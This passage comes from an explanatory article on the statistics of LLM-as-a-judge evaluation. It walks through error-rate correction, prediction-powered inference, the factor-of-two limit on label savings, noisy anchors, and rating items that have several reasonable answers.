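With 100 labels of each kind, the 95% confidence interval around 54.5% runs from about 46% to 64%. Labelling 200 random responses from the model and ignoring the judge would give a narrower interval, from about 48% to 61%.

Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected estimate beats human labels alone. If the judge is equally accurate on correct and incorrect responses, it must be right at least 85% of the time. A judge that is right 90% of the time helps only if the model's true rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini met it.

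Over 100 random splits of the Chatbot Arena data, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95–99% of the time, depending on the model, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

### Prediction-powered inference

The error-rate correction uses labels only to learn about the judge. If the labelled responses come from the model under evaluation, they also contain direct evidence about that model. Prediction-powered inference uses both kinds of information:

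1. The judge grades a large number of the model's responses. Suppose it passes 70% of 10,000.
2. People label a random sample of 200 further responses from the same model and accept 114 of them, or 57%.
3. The judge grades the same 200 and passes 144, or 72%, so it is too generous by 15 points.
4. The developer subtracts 15 points from 70% and gets 55%.

The human labels alone would have given an estimate of 57%. But the judge passed a slightly higher share of the labelled sample than of the other responses, which suggests the sample was a little better than average.

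The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, but a bad judge adds noise. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = 57% + λ · (70% − 72%).

The weight λ is 1 in the ordinary method and 0 when the judge is ignored. For the judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.6, the best weight is about 0.65, which gives 55.7%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples even the ordinary method is more precise than the error-rate correction. With pass-or-fail verdicts, PPI++ with the best weight reaches the theoretical limit of precision for methods that make no further assumptions.

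The next table gives the 95% margins of error for this judge with 200 labels, a true rate of 54.5% and unlimited machine grades.

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 points |
| Error-rate correction | ±9.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.0 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight | ±5.5 points |

To reach ±5.5 points without the judge, the developer would need about 311 labels.

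### When the labels come from elsewhere

Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled responses to resemble the unlabelled ones. Suppose the labels come from an older, easier batch in which 80% of responses were correct. The judge would pass 84% of that batch, so the method would subtract only 4 points and estimate that 66% of the new responses are correct, instead of 54.5%. The error-rate correction would still give 54.5%, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how many responses are correct. Lee and colleagues prefer the error-rate correction for this reason.

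This advantage depends on the judge having the same error rates on both sets of responses. Suppose a second model is also right 54.5% of the time, but its wrong answers are more convincing, so the judge's specificity falls to 0.4. The judge passes 79% of its responses, and correcting with the first model's error rates gives an estimated accuracy of 71%. The raw verdicts made the second model look 9 points better than the first, and the correction widens this false gap to 17 points.

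Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a case with real models when comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on two subjects from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. One of the judges was Mistral Large. Fiedler measures a judge's quality with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In biology, Mistral Large's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

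| | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | 4.8 | 0.3 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Correction, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Correction, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) |
| PPI++ | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) |

In biology, the correction with shared error rates favored the wrong model with high confidence. PPI++ favored the right one but overstated its lead by 10 points, and its interval did not contain the true value. In mathematics, the two values of J, 0.40 and 0.52, were not clearly different statistically, yet the shared-rate correction still showed a false lead for Qwen. Testing whether J differs between models can therefore reveal a bad comparison, but a comparison can still be wrong when the test finds no clear difference.

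Fiedler recommends that evaluations report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals, and the difference in J between the models being compared. They should also state which correction they use, which models' responses the labels cover, and which sources of randomness the intervals include. If J is low or differs between models, he advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) partly addresses the problem by extending its method to let a judge's performance vary between kinds of output.

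### The factor-of-two limit

Even with ideal labels, a judge can save only so much human work. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, derive the limit from the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. With unlimited machine grades, n human labels are worth at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge. In the example above, ρ² is 0.36, so 200 labels are worth 311. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better if the labelled responses are a random sample and the method uses only the verdicts. They also prove that ρ² is at most 1/2 if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers (and at least half the time). Such a judge can at most double the value of each label.

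Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a judge makes 10 mistakes in marking them. The most helpful judge of this kind makes only false alarms. It passes 80 correct answers and fails 20, of which 10 are actually wrong. The passed answers need no further checking, but each failed answer has a 50% chance of being correct. The variance per answer is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 without the judge and 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 with it, so each label used with the judge is worth 0.09/0.05 = 1.8 labels without it. The ratio approaches 2 when the model is nearly perfect and the judge is equally accurate.

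Other judges with the same number of mistakes save less:

| The judge's 10 mistakes | Pass rate | Value of 100 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Fails 10 correct answers | 80% | 180 |
| Fails 5 correct answers, passes 5 wrong ones | 90% | 125 |
| Passes 10 wrong answers | 100% | 100 |

All three judges agree with the correct verdict 90% of the time, so a high agreement rate does not guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of trusted labels needed. The second judge's pass rate is exactly right, but the developer needs labels to find that out.

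High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking of models either. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets them right plus 10 more. A scores 95 and B scores 90 when marked against the judge's answers, because each question that a model gets right and the judge gets wrong counts against the model.

Dorner and colleagues calculated how much model judges could reduce the number of trusted labels needed, for models from 2024 and earlier. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, pass-or-fail verdicts doubled the value of labels only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's judgments sometimes came close to doubling the value of labels but never did.

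The limit rises when judging is easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could make each trusted label as informative as up to four labels used without a judge. The theorem also applies to a panel's combined verdict, so adding members avoids the limit only if it makes the panel more accurate than the model it evaluates.

Qu, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer*, estimate how often a panel is wrong by borrowing information from other datasets, accepting some bias in return. In their panels of 11 judges, nearly all the judges were right or nearly all were wrong on most items, and the majority's error rate stayed about level as the panel grew. They therefore fit one distribution of correct votes for easy items and another for hard ones, then adjust both towards distributions from labelled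 datasets with similar text. With only 10 labelled items, the average error margin was 10.84%, larger than most of the gains from using a panel. The method relies on judges making similar mistakes on similar text.

### Noisy anchors

The discussion so far assumes that the labels are correct. Afrin and Shihab show that a noisy anchor makes the graders appear to share an error even if they don't. If the anchor's value for a response is the true quality q plus an error η, grader j's apparent error is its real error minus η. The same η enters every grader's apparent error, so it increases all their variances and covariances by the variance of η. But η cancels from the differences between graders, so their disagreement is unchanged.

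For example, suppose four graders have independent errors with a variance of 1, and the anchor's error also has a variance of 1. Measured against the anchor, each grader appears to have an error variance of 2, and the errors of each pair appear to have a correlation of 0.5. The error variance of the graders' mean looks like 1.25 instead of 0.25, and the panel seems to be worth 1.6 independent graders instead of four.

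A second anchor can remove this effect. Let e be the ensemble's real error, and η₁ and η₂ the errors of the two anchors. The developer multiplies the apparent error measured against one anchor by the apparent error measured against the other:

(e − η₁)(e − η₂) = e² − eη₁ − eη₂ + η₁η₂.

If all three errors average zero and are uncorrelated, the last three terms average zero, leaving only the variance of e. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, Afrin and Shihab increased the noise variance of each anchor from 0 to 1. The estimate from one anchor rose from 0.621 to 1.626, while the estimate from two anchors stayed between 0.621 and 0.623.

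Two anchors still cannot reveal a bias they share with the graders, and reward models used as anchors could easily share one if they learned from similar preferences. Afrin and Shihab consider the method most credible when the anchors work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate judge.

Exact checkers are rare for open-ended writing, and other anchors may give conflicting scores. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as anchors. The rank correlation between the two models' scores was 0.42 on grade-school maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, the estimated quality lost by following the ensemble's choice was 4.0 using one anchor and 7.3 using the other.

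### A guarantee that needs too many labels

Afrin and Shihab also use two anchors to estimate the size of the ensemble's errors, which they need in order to limit how much it overrates its best-of-K choice. For each of m prompts, they take two responses and measure the difference between the ensemble's errors on them, once with each anchor. Taking the difference removes the prompt's offset. Half the average product of the two measurements estimates the error variance. To turn this estimate into an upper limit that holds with probability 1 − δ, they add an allowance for chance,

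C₁C₂ · √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)),

where C₁ and C₂ are the largest possible values of the two measurements.

The test used grade-school maths problems, with an exact check of the answer and a reward model as anchors. With scores from 0 to 1, C₁ and C₂ are both 2. For 80 pairs and δ = 0.025, the allowance is about 0.61, while the median estimate of the variance was 0.017. In all 855 combinations of panel, voting rule and K, the resulting guarantee was valid but uninformative, because its upper limit on the error was the largest value the scale allows.

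Reducing the allowance to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs, and the guarantee would still not be useful for choosing among 32 responses. The bound has another term for rare large errors, (c/3) · ln(K/δ), where c is the largest possible error. With c = 2, K = 32 and δ = 0.025, this term alone is about 4.8, more than twice the largest possible error. Afrin and Shihab also give a tighter formula, but at the median variance it still exceeds 2. A useful guarantee would need stronger assumptions about how rare large errors are, or a narrower scale.

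### When no single label is correct

Some items, like the question about the gold or silver necklace, have no single correct label. Guerdan and colleagues separate three causes of variation in human ratings: raters interpret an item differently, they have lapses of attention, and they have to pick one option when they consider several reasonable. The last cause can mislead a developer choosing a judge.

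Suppose raters label 100 comments as toxic or not toxic. Sixty are clear. On the other 40, every rater finds both answers reasonable but picks "not toxic" when forced to choose. Judge A also picks "not toxic" on those 40, but it gets 10 of the clear comments wrong. Judge B picks "toxic" on those 40 and gets every clear comment right.

| | Agreement with forced choices | Verdicts that raters find reasonable |
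|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 90% | 90% |
| Judge B | 60% | 100% |

The usual validation would select judge A, although judge B is the only one that never gives an unreasonable verdict. In Guerdan and colleagues' test on toxic comments, the judge selected by the usual validation performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allows for several reasonable answers.

The statistical corrections do not solve this problem. Prediction-powered inference treats the human label as the truth, so it would adjust judge B's results towards the raters' forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues raise the same concern about rankings based on the Bradley-Terry model.

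Forced choices don't show which other answers a rater would have accepted, so collecting more of them would not help. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option with instructions to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. A developer who already has many forced choices could ask a smaller group of raters both the forced-choice question and one of these alternatives. Their answers would show how often someone who picks "not toxic" would also accept "toxic", and the developer could use that rate to reinterpret the older labels.
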